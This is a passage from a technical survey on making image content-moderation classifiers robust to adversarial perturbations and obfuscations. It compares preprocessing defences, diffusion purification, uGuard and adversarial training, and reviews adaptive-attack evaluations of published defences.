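Here α_k is the weight of view k, sim_k is the similarity between the two encodings of that view, and τ is a scaling factor. For example, three views might have weights of 0.6 for the smoothed view, 0.3 for the silhouette and 0.1 for the original. If a picture's similarities to one template are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.64. Similarities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 to another template give 0.40. With equal weights, the sums would be nearly the same, at 0.47 and 0.43.

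The test set combined hateful illusions with harmless ones that hide digits. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of harmful images flagged and the share of harmless images passed, so a system that flags everything scores 50%.

| System | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed filters, no training | About 60% at most |
| Trained on the original view only | 79.5% |
| Seven views with equal weights | 89.1% |
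| Seven views with learned weights | 93.2% |

The low scores for fixed filters suggest that some of the gains in Qu and colleagues' filter test would come with many false alarms, although the two studies used different classifiers. Much of the difference between 60% and 93.2% comes from training, which the fixed filters did not have. Among the trained systems, the extra views added about 10 points and the learned weights another 4. The 4-point gain is uncertain because the full system's score varied by about 3 points between training runs.

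The learned weights varied with the image. The system relied mainly on the smoothed view for hidden words, and also used the figure-ground views for symbols that were easy to see. Most of the harmful images it missed contained faint symbols, and the brightness threshold tended to fail on snow, patterned clothing and cluttered scenes.

The system wrongly flagged 9.4% of the harmless illusions. That rate would be far too high for ordinary uploads, but it may not apply to them, because every harmless picture in the test was an illusion containing a digit. A platform would need to test the system on ordinary photographs before using it.

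Chen and Soydaner present the templates as a way to add new symbols without retraining. This works for naming the hidden message, but a new template would not by itself cause the system to flag anything, because the separate network in step 5 makes that decision without using the matched template. They also report lower accuracy on families of symbols that were absent from training. They did not test an adaptive attack.

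With the seven views, a small vision-language model also answered 98.2% of questions about hidden text and objects correctly, compared with 17.0% from the original picture alone. The scoring was generous, since the model got credit if its answer from any one view was correct. A content filter that flagged a picture whenever any view looked harmful would have the same problem with false alarms as a filter that checks several regions.

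### Finding the alteration instead of the subject

A system can also search for the attacker's change and remove only that. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, describe the usual defence against patches as two stages: locate the patch, then neutralise it before the classifier sees the picture. If p_jk is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and c is a fill colour, the rule is the reverse of background suppression:

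T(x)_jk = (1 − p_jk) · x_jk + p_jk · c

Segment and Complete trains a segmenter to outline patches, extends any ragged outline to a full patch shape so that no fragments remain, and blanks the completed area. Unlike a subject mask, this method keeps the surroundings and can remove a patch that overlaps the subject, but blanking that patch leaves a hole in the subject.

The segmenter has to be trained to recognise patches. Yang and colleagues criticise this whole group of defences for relying on assumptions about the attack. Computed patches tend to have a conspicuous texture, but an uploader can cover part of a picture with an emoji or a logo, which a segmenter trained on computed patches may classify as ordinary content.

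*Inpainting* fills the gap with plausible content instead of a flat colour. Popovici (2025), in *MSID*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, combines it with a search that does not depend on the appearance of the patch:

1. Divide the picture into small regions of similar colour, at three levels of detail.
2. Hide regions and record how much the classifier's output changes.
3. Combine the three sets of results and mark the regions to which the classifier is most sensitive.
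4. Repaint these regions with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise.
5. Smooth out any visible traces of the repainting.

On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, MSID had a clean accuracy of 90.23%, compared with 94.55% for the undefended classifier. Its robust accuracy was 87.89% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Popovici lists at most 67.73% for adversarially trained networks of the same design. This comparison favours MSID because the attacker knew the classifier but not the inpainting, while adversarially trained networks have no extra step that an attacker could miss.

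The thesis also tests an attack closer to real obfuscation. The attack uses a colourisation model to recolour objects, so the changes can be large while the picture still looks natural. MSID labelled 75.19% of these images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 64.84% on ImageNet.

Recognising faces was harder. Clean accuracy fell from 89.05% to 77.23%, and robust accuracy was 57.95% at a budget of 4/255. Repainting part of a face probably destroys the details that distinguish one person from another. A content filter has a related problem, because in an unaltered forbidden picture the classifier is likely to be most sensitive to the forbidden object, and the system might paint over that object.

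The search also takes a lot of computation. For larger photographs, Popovici uses 100, 200 and 300 regions at the three levels. If the system hides them one at a time, it runs the classifier 600 times before any repainting. With a ResNet-50, those runs take about 2.4 trillion multiply-add operations, nearly as many as the largest version of the original SAM uses.

### Diffusion purification

*Diffusion purification* treats the whole picture as suspicious. It relies on a diffusion model that has learned from ordinary images to remove noise a little at a time. The defence has three steps:

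1. Add random noise to the uploaded picture.
2. Run the diffusion model to remove the noise.
3. Classify the result.

The noisy picture after t steps is:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · η

Here η is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. An attacker's change δ shrinks to √ᾱ_t · δ, while the noise grows. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and ᾱ_t is 0.9, a change of 8/255 of the pixel range shrinks from 0.063 to 0.060, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.316. The noise is about five times as large as the attacker's change, so the model will probably remove much of both.

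The same calculation shows why a visible obfuscation is harder to remove. A white banner over a black area changes each pixel by 2, which shrinks only to 1.90, six times the standard deviation of the noise. The diffusion model will therefore restore the banner as part of the picture. To hide the banner, the system would have to add so much noise that the subject disappeared as well. Popovici similarly considers existing diffusion defences vulnerable to recolouring.

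Even for small perturbations, the amount of noise is a compromise. Belousov and colleagues tested a weak and a strong noise setting on DINOv2, using the same non-adaptive attacks as before.

| Preprocessing | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| Diffusion, little noise | 95.54% | 46.26% | 2.23% |
| Diffusion, much noise | 80.60% | 79.42% | 79.42% |
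| 3 levels with dithering, then blur | 90.83% | 88.99% | 79.55% |

Adding a little noise didn't reduce clean accuracy, but the stronger attack still got through. The attacks had almost no effect when a lot of noise was added, but the classifier then made mistakes because the diffusion model had redrawn the images. Dithering and blur matched the diffusion model under SIA and were 10 points better on clean images. These results cover only one classifier at a small budget, but they give little reason to use a diffusion model before trying a filter that takes little compute.

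Repainting selected regions of an image may preserve more than redrawing all of it. In Popovici's comparison on CIFAR-10, purifying the whole image gave 78.21% robust accuracy, nearly 10 points lower than MSID, which repaints only selected regions. Clean accuracy was similar. On faces, purifying the whole image gave 50.10% robust accuracy, about 8 points lower than MSID.

Most of the running time goes into removing the noise, because each step requires a complete run of the diffusion model:

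time per image = n · (time for one run of the diffusion model) + time for the classifier

If each run took 20 milliseconds, 100 runs per picture would take 2 seconds, and a platform with 10 million uploads a day would need about 230 processors running around the clock. Fewer, larger steps save time but may restore the picture less accurately. Inpainting can also require many runs. Popovici's settings combine 20 noise levels with 20 repetitions, or up to 400 runs per picture if the system repeats every level.

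The random noise can also change the classifier's decision from one upload to the next. If a forbidden picture has a 10% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, an uploader who tries ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting it through. The platform can prevent this by fixing the noise for each file or keeping a record of rejected files, but a slightly edited copy would count as a new file.

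### uGuard

Bethany and colleagues' own defence, uGuard, rebuilds only the fine detail and then uses a classifier that they have also made more robust. (The "obfuscation" in their title means blacking out unsafe regions to protect viewers.) Their starting assumption is that most of an attacker's perturbation lies in the fine detail. The system therefore separates out a smooth version of the picture, x_low, by minimising:

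½‖x_low − x‖² + (λ/2) · Σ‖G_j x_low‖²

The first term keeps x_low close to the original, and the second penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which G_j measures along each axis of the picture. A larger λ gives a smoother result. What remains, x_high = x − x_low, is the fine detail. uGuard discards it and builds a replacement from a dictionary of small patterns learned from clean images:

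rebuilt picture = x_low + replacement for x_high

uGuard has a separate dictionary for each class of image, such as explicit and harmless. To choose one, Bethany and colleagues run their robust classifier on the uploaded picture and see which class its internal features most resemble. They use the classifier again after the reconstruction. If an attack misleads the classifier the first time, uGuard may rebuild an explicit picture with details typical of harmless ones.

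The classifier is trained on attacked images, with an extra penalty when the features of an attacked image lie far from those of clean images in the same class. This is meant to teach it what the class looks like instead of having it memorise particular attacks, but the method still relies on the developers knowing which types of attack to expect.

Bethany and colleagues report that uGuard reconstructed 90.94% of unsafe images. On explicit deepfakes and self-harm pictures collected from two websites, the complete system neutralised 91.47% of the attacked images by blacking out the unsafe parts. The second figure measures the reconstruction, classifier and blacking out together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

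The reconstruction can do much less against visible obfuscations. The smoothing step is linear, so any alteration splits into a smooth part and a detailed part, and uGuard keeps all of the smooth part. It may soften the edges of a banner or remove fine noise, but it leaves the body of the banner, a change of colour or a rotation in the image that the classifier receives.

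## How adversarial training works and what it protects

uGuard rebuilds each picture and then relies on a classifier that has trained on attacked images. Adversarial training skips the rebuilding and puts all the work into the classifier. The developers look for weights θ that keep the loss low even after an attacker has made the worst change that the perturbation budget allows:

min over θ of the average, over labelled images (x, y), of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

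The inner maximum is a small-perturbation attack on one image. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the attacked images. Finding the exact maximum for a deep network is impractical, so developers approximate it, usually with PGD. Training then repeats this loop:

1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Add a random change to each image, within the budget.
3. Work out which direction of change in each pixel value would raise the loss, and move every value a small step in that direction. Cut back any total change larger than ε. Do this K times.
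4. Update the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.
5. Take the next batch and compute new perturbations against the updated weights.

If α is the size of a step and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, each repetition of step 3 is:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a common setup for CIFAR-10, with ten attack steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Ten steps can move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. The attack always targets the latest version of the network, so the network cannot succeed by memorising a fixed set of altered images.

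### What training does to a linear score

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact answer. The attacker can take ε · Σ|w_i| off the score of a forbidden picture, or add the same amount to the score of an innocent one. Let y be 1 for forbidden pictures and −1 for innocent ones, and let b be the threshold for flagging. After the worst attack, a picture's distance on the correct side of the threshold is:

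y · (w·x − b) − ε · Σ|w_i|

Adversarial training is therefore ordinary training with ε · Σ|w_i| subtracted from every picture's margin. Background masking removes the background's terms from this sum, while adversarial training shrinks all the terms, including those on the subject, which no mask can remove.

In the earlier six-pixel masking example, the weights were 0.9, −0.6 and 0.5 on the subject and 0.4, −0.3 and 0.3 on the background. Suppose adversarial training changes them to 0.7, −0.3 and 0.2 on the subject and 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1 on the background. The filter flags any score above 0.15.

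| Classifier | Score before attack | Σ\|w_i\| | Score after attack, ε = 0.1 | Budget needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.40 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 0.083 |
| Original weights with mask | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| New weights | 0.38 | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.153 |
| New weights with mask | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.200 |

Halving every weight would not help, because it would halve the score along with the attacker's influence. Training has to favour pixels that contribute a lot to the score relative to their weights. Roughly, a pixel is worth using only if its average values in forbidden and innocent pictures differ by more than 2ε, since an attacker can move each average towards the other by ε.

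In a deep network, gradients take the place of the weights. Tong and colleagues plotted these gradients and found that an ordinary network's looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed the visible shapes in the picture.

### Current records

Strong attacks completely defeat ordinary networks trained without adversarial training. In late 2020, the ranking in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* included an ordinary WideResNet, a convolutional network with unusually wide layers. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.78% on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network at the time reached 65.87% under the same attack.

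Later gains came largely from bigger networks and more training images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 network on 500 million samples, most of them generated by diffusion models. The highest RobustBench entry that *VanillaBench* found uses the same architecture and adds MeanSparse, a post-training step that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features.

Robust accuracy on ImageNet has risen even faster. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) claimed a record of 38.61% at a budget of 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported 71.0% with a vision transformer of about a billion parameters, trained on more than a billion images from the web. Many of these images had captions but no labels, so the attack used in training made each of these match its caption less well, and the network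 learned to restore the match.

| Data and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | *VanillaBench* |
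| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-B transformer, 2022 | 74.36% | 38.61% | *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% | *VanillaBench* |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g transformer, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. If they used the standard budget of 4/255, this is the highest figure so far. Its half-point lead over Wang and colleagues' result is too small to rank the two methods, because Wang and colleagues tested on 5,000 images, which gives a sampling error of more than half a point.

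The record CIFAR-10 scores may slightly overstate the networks' robustness. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether large synthetic training sets contain pictures so similar to the test images that they inflate the scores.

Some of the errors that remain after adversarial training occur because the attack has changed what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that their best network got wrong and asked three members of their team and GPT-4 to label them. They judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else, which fooled most of the people as well as the network. An uploader would have no use for such a picture, because viewers could not recognise the original content either. Excluding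 the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

If people labelled all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes and predicted from the trend that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. The human estimate comes from a small sample of three colleagues, and people may cope better with attacks on full-sized photographs, since CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels across.

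### Why clean accuracy falls

The linear classifier shows why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Suppose a faint texture makes one pixel value 0.04 higher on average in forbidden pictures than in innocent ones. An ordinary classifier can combine hundreds of such weak clues into a reliable decision. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can close a gap of up to 0.063 between the two averages, which is enough to reverse all of these clues at once. Adversarial training therefore teaches the network to ignore them, even though they help it classify unaltered pictures.

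*VanillaBench* measured the loss for the robust models on RobustBench by comparing each with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

| Data and budget | Mean clean accuracy of robust models | Mean difference from ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.49% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.61% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.12% | −8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but are sorted into 100 classes instead of ten. The larger loss suggests that weak clues matter more for finer distinctions. A filter with only two answers might lose less than these tests suggest, although telling a swimsuit photograph from pornography can also be a fine distinction. The CIFAR-100 figure is the least certain of the three because most of the comparisons used a similar design rather than an exact match. With exact matches only, the difference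 was 14.0 points.

The loss of clean accuracy depends on the perturbation budget. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with a version of adversarial training that needs less compute. As the budget rose from 2/255 to 4/255 and 8/255, clean accuracy fell from 89.0% to 85.7% and 79.8%. Robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack at each budget, fell from 76.1% to 62.1% and 42.4%. At very small budgets, the loss of clean accuracy can disappear. *RobustART* (2021) found that training partly on perturbations of up to 0.5/255 raised the clean accuracy of transformers on ImageNet but lowered that of convolutional networks.

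Developers can also adjust the balance through the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues use a version called TRADES:

loss = L(f(x), y) + β · (difference between the outputs for x and x + δ)

The first term rewards correct labels on clean images, and the second rewards giving the same answer after the attack. A larger β favours robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues set it to 5.

More data improves both measures. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models on RobustBench rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. Wang and colleagues' largest model reached 83.9%. That matches many ordinary networks, but an ordinary transformer of the same size would probably do better if it were trained on the same billion images.

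### Protection outside the training attack

A robust accuracy of 71% applies to one type of perturbation at one budget. In the linear example, the score falls steadily by Σ|w_i| for each unit of ε, with no sudden drop at the training budget. A network trained at 4/255 will therefore usually keep some protection at 5/255, but much larger changes can defeat it. When Tong and colleagues increased the budget tenfold in the image background only, an adversarially trained network's accuracy fell below 10%.

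Researchers have studied the transfer of robustness most closely between different measures of perturbation size. These measures include the largest change to any pixel value; ℓ2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes; and ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes. An ℓ1 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels completely.

Wang and colleagues trained their ViT-g only against attacks with the usual per-pixel limit, then tested it against all three types. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, its robust accuracy was 70.4%, almost the same as against the attack it had trained on. At an ℓ1 budget of 75, accuracy fell to 46.7%, which was still about 13 points better than any earlier network with the same kind of training. Scale therefore improved protection against new types of attack as well as the one used in training. Architecture also matters. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh,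 Croce and Hein (2023) used a few convolutional layers in place of the layer that cuts a picture into patches, and adjusted the training. Robustness improved more against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which the networks had not trained on, than against the training attack.

Transfer is usually less complete than in the ViT-g's ℓ2 result. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between measures. The models were not RobustBench's ten most robust, so the gap may be different for those.

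These budgets are far smaller than the changes most obfuscations make. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ1 budget of 75 is enough to turn 25 black pixels white. Covering a black area with a white sticker 50 pixels wide and 50 high takes 7,500, a hundred times as much. The sticker also changes each pixel by about 64 times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Only direct tests on visible obfuscations can show whether any of the protection carries over to them.

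The evidence is more encouraging for natural damage. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether adversarial training helped at all, but Kireev and colleagues found in 2021 that it improved accuracy on common corruptions if the budget was suitably small. *RobustART* also tested corrupted images and concluded that adversarial training makes transformers more robust generally. The linear example suggests that noise should be the easiest case, because smaller weights reduce the effect of small independent changes to pixels, whether or not an attacker chose them. Fog and low contrast change the whole picture together, often by much more than ε, so there is less reason to expect a benefit.

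A perturbation budget that suits natural damage, such as noise or blur, may be too small to stop a strong attack. A platform that trains at 8/255 to score well under AutoAttack could lose more clean accuracy than is necessary to handle noisy or blurred uploads, so it should test several budgets on its own images.

### Separate budgets for subject and background

Tong and colleagues' training method, which allows larger perturbations in the background than on the subject, sets a budget of ε_F for the foreground and ε_B for the background. With m as the segmentation mask, the inner maximum becomes:

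max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖m · δ‖ ≤ ε_F and ‖(1 − m) · δ‖ ≤ ε_B

In each step, the attack splits the perturbation in two, updates the halves separately, cuts each back to its own budget and puts them together again. For a linear classifier under the usual per-pixel limit, the attacker's influence would be:

largest drop = ε_F · Σ|w_i| over the subject + ε_B · Σ|w_i| over the background

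If ε_B is ten times ε_F, training penalizes a weight on the background ten times as much as an equal weight on the subject, so it keeps background weights only where the background is very informative. As ε_B grows, the classifier becomes more like one that uses a mask, but it doesn't need a mask for each upload.

Training still requires masks. Tong and colleagues used the dataset's own outlines for small images cropped from MS-COCO. For larger photographs, they used DeepGaze II, a model that predicts where people will look, and treated the areas it predicted would draw the most attention as foreground.

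Their main test used ten ImageNet classes, such as cars, dogs and zebras, and measured perturbations by ℓ2. The budget was 2 for the foreground and 20 for the background, or roughly 2/255 and 19/255 per pixel value if each is spread evenly over half of an image 224 pixels wide. A network given ordinary adversarial training with a single budget of 2 scored below 10% against this attack. Training with both budgets raised accuracy by up to 40 points, with a fairly small loss on clean images.

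The two-budget network also did better against some attacks that applied one budget to the whole image. When the ℓ2 budget exceeded 3, it was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than the network given ordinary adversarial training. It was also more robust to attacks with a per-pixel limit, although neither network had trained on them. Both networks were fairly robust to an attack that changes only a few pixels. Part of the two-budget network's advantage at larger budgets may come from having trained on larger perturbations. A network trained with a uniform budget between 2 and 20 would have been a fairer comparison.

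The test set had only 100 photographs, ten from each class, so each photograph counts for one percentage point. A gain of 40 points is too large to be chance, but small differences could be. Tong and colleagues report similar results on the MS-COCO pictures, with 1,200 test images.

Another variant, from 2025, keeps a single budget and uses the background to correct what the network learns. For each training image, it computes a second perturbation that lowers the loss instead of raising it, which produces an easy version of the picture. A map of the areas that most influence an ordinary network then separates subject from background, and the network scores the background of the easy version by itself. If z stands for the raw scores for the easy version and z_B for those of its background, the target is:

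z* = z − z_B

Training pushes the network's output for the attacked image towards z*. Any evidence from the background cancels out, so the network gains less by relying on it.

The quality of the map affects both clean and robust accuracy. In a CIFAR-10 test at 8/255, a WideResNet without a map had 82.94% clean accuracy and 52.17% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Maps from Grad-CAM, a quick gradient-based method, raised these to 83.95% and 53.10%, and masks from SAM raised them to 85.65% and 56.38%. An accurate segmenter can therefore improve a classifier even if the platform never runs the segmenter on an upload. However, both methods train on computed perturbations, and neither result shows what happens when an uploader replaces the background with a different scene.

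### What the training costs

Each of the K attack steps runs the network forwards and then backwards, much as a weight update does. One weight update follows these steps, so adversarial training takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Wang and colleagues' own figures fit this rule, with two steps taking 1.5 times as much computation as one, and three steps twice as much. The rule is only approximate. Bartoldson and colleagues put training with ten steps at 9 times the ordinary computation instead of 11, and one estimate that Wang and colleagues cite ranges from 3 to 30 times.

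The most obvious way to reduce the computation is to generate each training attack in a single step, but this can fail badly. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a WideResNet trained with single-step FGSM and a perturbation budget of 8/255 had 84.89% clean accuracy but 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The network had learned to withstand the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal this failure, so developers have to test with a stronger attack during training.

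One-step methods have become more reliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, it did not collapse in any of four runs and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a small ResNet-18. The only better result in the comparison came from a multi-step method that needed several times as much computation.

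Wang and colleagues save computation by starting with small images and weak attacks. Their network first trains for a long time on images 112 pixels wide with one attack step, then briefly on images 224 pixels wide with three. For a medium-sized transformer, the smaller images reduced computation by 75% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy under PGD by 2 points. Using three attack steps in the first stage as well doubled that stage's computation without improving robustness.

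Adversarial training is a one-off cost, while a downloaded segmenter costs nothing to train but runs on every upload. The number of uploads at which the two costs are equal is easy to estimate. Take one forward pass of the classifier as the unit. An ordinary training step costs about three units, because the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward one. If each attack step also costs three, then K steps on n images over E rounds of training add 3KnE units. With a segmenter that costs r units per upload, the break-even point is:

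number of uploads = 3KnE ÷ r

For example, if K = 3, n = 1.28 million (the size of ImageNet), E = 100 and r = 20, the break-even point is about 58 million uploads. A platform that receives 10 million uploads a day would reach it in six days. After that, the segmenter uses more total compute than adversarial training.

The break-even point depends heavily on r. With the largest version of the original SAM and a ResNet-50, r is more than 700, and the break-even point falls to about 1.6 million uploads, or four hours. With a tiny segmenter that needs no more compute than the classifier, reaching it would take 115 days. Repeated training raises the break-even point, because a platform that retrained its filter every month would use the 3KnE units each time, plus the compute for any trial runs to choose the budget.

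This calculation compares only computation, not protection, and it assumes that the classifier stays the same size. The most robust networks, however, are very large. A platform that replaced a ResNet-50 with a billion-parameter transformer would have to run the larger network on every upload. Bartoldson and colleagues found that developers can avoid some of this extra computation by training smaller networks for longer. They estimate that a network half the size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same result. One of their networks, with 79 million parameters, reached 71.59% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about a percentage point more than an earlier record holder with 267 million.

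## Preprocessing and adversarial training when the attacker knows the defence

Rounding pixel values shows how a preprocessing defence can look strong in a test and still be weak. Suppose a filter rounds every pixel to the nearest of five brightness levels (0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1). A pixel at 0.30 becomes 0.25. If an attacker raises the original value to 0.33, the pixel still becomes 0.25, so the filter erases the change. If the attacker raises it to 0.38, it crosses the threshold at 0.375 and becomes 0.50, so the filter turns a change of 0.08 into one of 0.25.

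If pixel values are evenly spread, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) can push roughly one pixel in eight over a threshold and up to the next level. As with the three-level filter described earlier, these jumps make up on average for the changes that rounding erases. An attacker who knows the levels can leave the other pixels unchanged.

A tester can easily miss this, because attacks such as PGD follow the gradient of the loss. For a system f(T(x)), the chain rule splits the gradient in two:

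gradient with respect to x = (rate at which T(x) changes with x) × (gradient with respect to T(x))

The output of rounding is constant between two thresholds, so its derivative there is zero. This makes the whole gradient zero, and PGD gets no direction to follow. The tester then records a robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy, even though image changes that would fool the classifier exist.

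### Recovering the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, solve this by approximating the gradient through T. They run the real defence to get the classifier's output, but replace T with a smooth function when they work out the gradient. Since most preprocessing leaves a picture looking much the same, the simplest replacement is to pretend that T(x) = x. The first factor then becomes 1:

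gradient with respect to x ≈ gradient of L(f(z), y) with respect to z, taken at z = T(x)

In the rounding example, suppose this gradient shows that brightening a pixel would raise the loss. Nine steps of 2/255 take the pixel from 0.30 to 0.371 without changing the classifier's input. The tenth takes it to 0.378, past the rounding threshold, and the input changes. The approximation is wrong at every step, but its direction is right often enough for the attack to succeed.

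Random defences need a different correction. If T adds noise or crops at random, the gradient for one random draw may be useless for the next. Evaluators average over n draws, T₁ to T_n:

gradient ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇L(f(T_k(x)), y), over k from 1 to n

The attack then looks for a change that works on most draws.

Athalye and colleagues use the term *obfuscated gradients* for cases where the design of a defence leaves gradient-based attacks without a useful gradient. The term describes a property of defences and has nothing to do with obfuscated images. They distinguish these types:

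| Type | Cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | Rounding, JPEG compression and other steps with no usable gradient | Approximate the gradient through the step |
| Stochastic | Random choices made for each image | Average over many draws |
| Vanishing or exploding | A long chain of repeated steps | Rewrite the problem to avoid the chain, or approximate it |

Test results can reveal that an attack is relying on an unreliable gradient. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and an attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one who can only submit images. Allowing larger changes to the image should raise the success rate, and with no limit on the changes the attack should always succeed. If any of these expectations fails, or if random guessing finds harmful changes that the gradient-based attack missed, the gradient is probably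 unreliable.

### Re-testing published defences

Athalye and colleagues applied these corrections to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The table gives some of the results, showing the accuracy each original paper claimed and the accuracy under the new attacks.

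| Defence | Test images | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, fewer colour levels, JPEG and two ways of rebuilding the image | ImageNet | Over 60% for the best | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which rebuilds the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of on-off switches | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
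| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |

The first row shows the transformations from *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, which tested them assuming an attacker who did not know about them. On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below what its developers had claimed. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust, and adding thermometer encoding made it less robust.

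Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested 13 newer defences in the same way. By then, nearly every paper on a new defence included an adaptive attack, but all 13 defences did worse than their papers had claimed. Some developers had reused attacks that broke earlier defences without fitting them to the new one, while others had designed their own attacks poorly. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

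ME-Net, one of the 13 defences, deletes a random share of an image's pixels, rebuilds the image from the rest and classifies the result. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, an attack that approximated the gradient without averaging it reduced ME-Net's accuracy to 35%. Averaging the gradient over 40 random draws reduced it to 15%. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net's classifier without the preprocessing, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, so most of the remaining robustness seems to have come from training on rebuilt images.

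Mixup inference, another preprocessing defence, blends the uploaded image with other images several times and averages the classifier's outputs. Its developers added it to an adversarially trained network and reported that accuracy under attack rose from 42.5% to about 57%. Their attack computed several perturbations separately and then averaged them. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient at each step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9% and removed almost all of the benefit.

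Tramèr and colleagues also examined a detector that rejects an image if adding random noise changes the label probabilities too much. This resembles Mukta and colleagues' proposal to compare the outputs with and without a filter. Researchers had already broken an earlier detector based on the same idea by making images that the classifier mislabelled so confidently that noise had little effect. The newer detector added a check for such images, and Tramèr and colleagues looked for images between the original and a confidently mislabelled version that would pass both checks.

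### Why adversarial training held up better

An adversarially trained classifier has no preprocessing step, so its gradient is usually informative and a standard attack comes fairly close to the worst case. Its training also includes attacks on the complete system. Developers of preprocessing defences typically train the classifier f on clean images and add the preprocessing step T later, so f has not been trained on the perturbations that survive T.

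This advantage depends on the attack used in training. Developers who combine adversarial training with a preprocessing step must also attack through that step during training, and if they approximate it poorly, the training examples are weak. ME-Net with adversarial training scored 32% under the averaged attack, whereas the same type of network scored over 40% with adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding probably failed in the same way, and single-step adversarial training can do so even without preprocessing.

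A system can use adversarially trained parts and still not be robust. One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested used a separate adversarially trained detector for each class. Its developers had tested it carefully, but their attack's loss used part of the budget on detectors it did not need to fool. A better loss lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

### Diffusion purification with exact gradients

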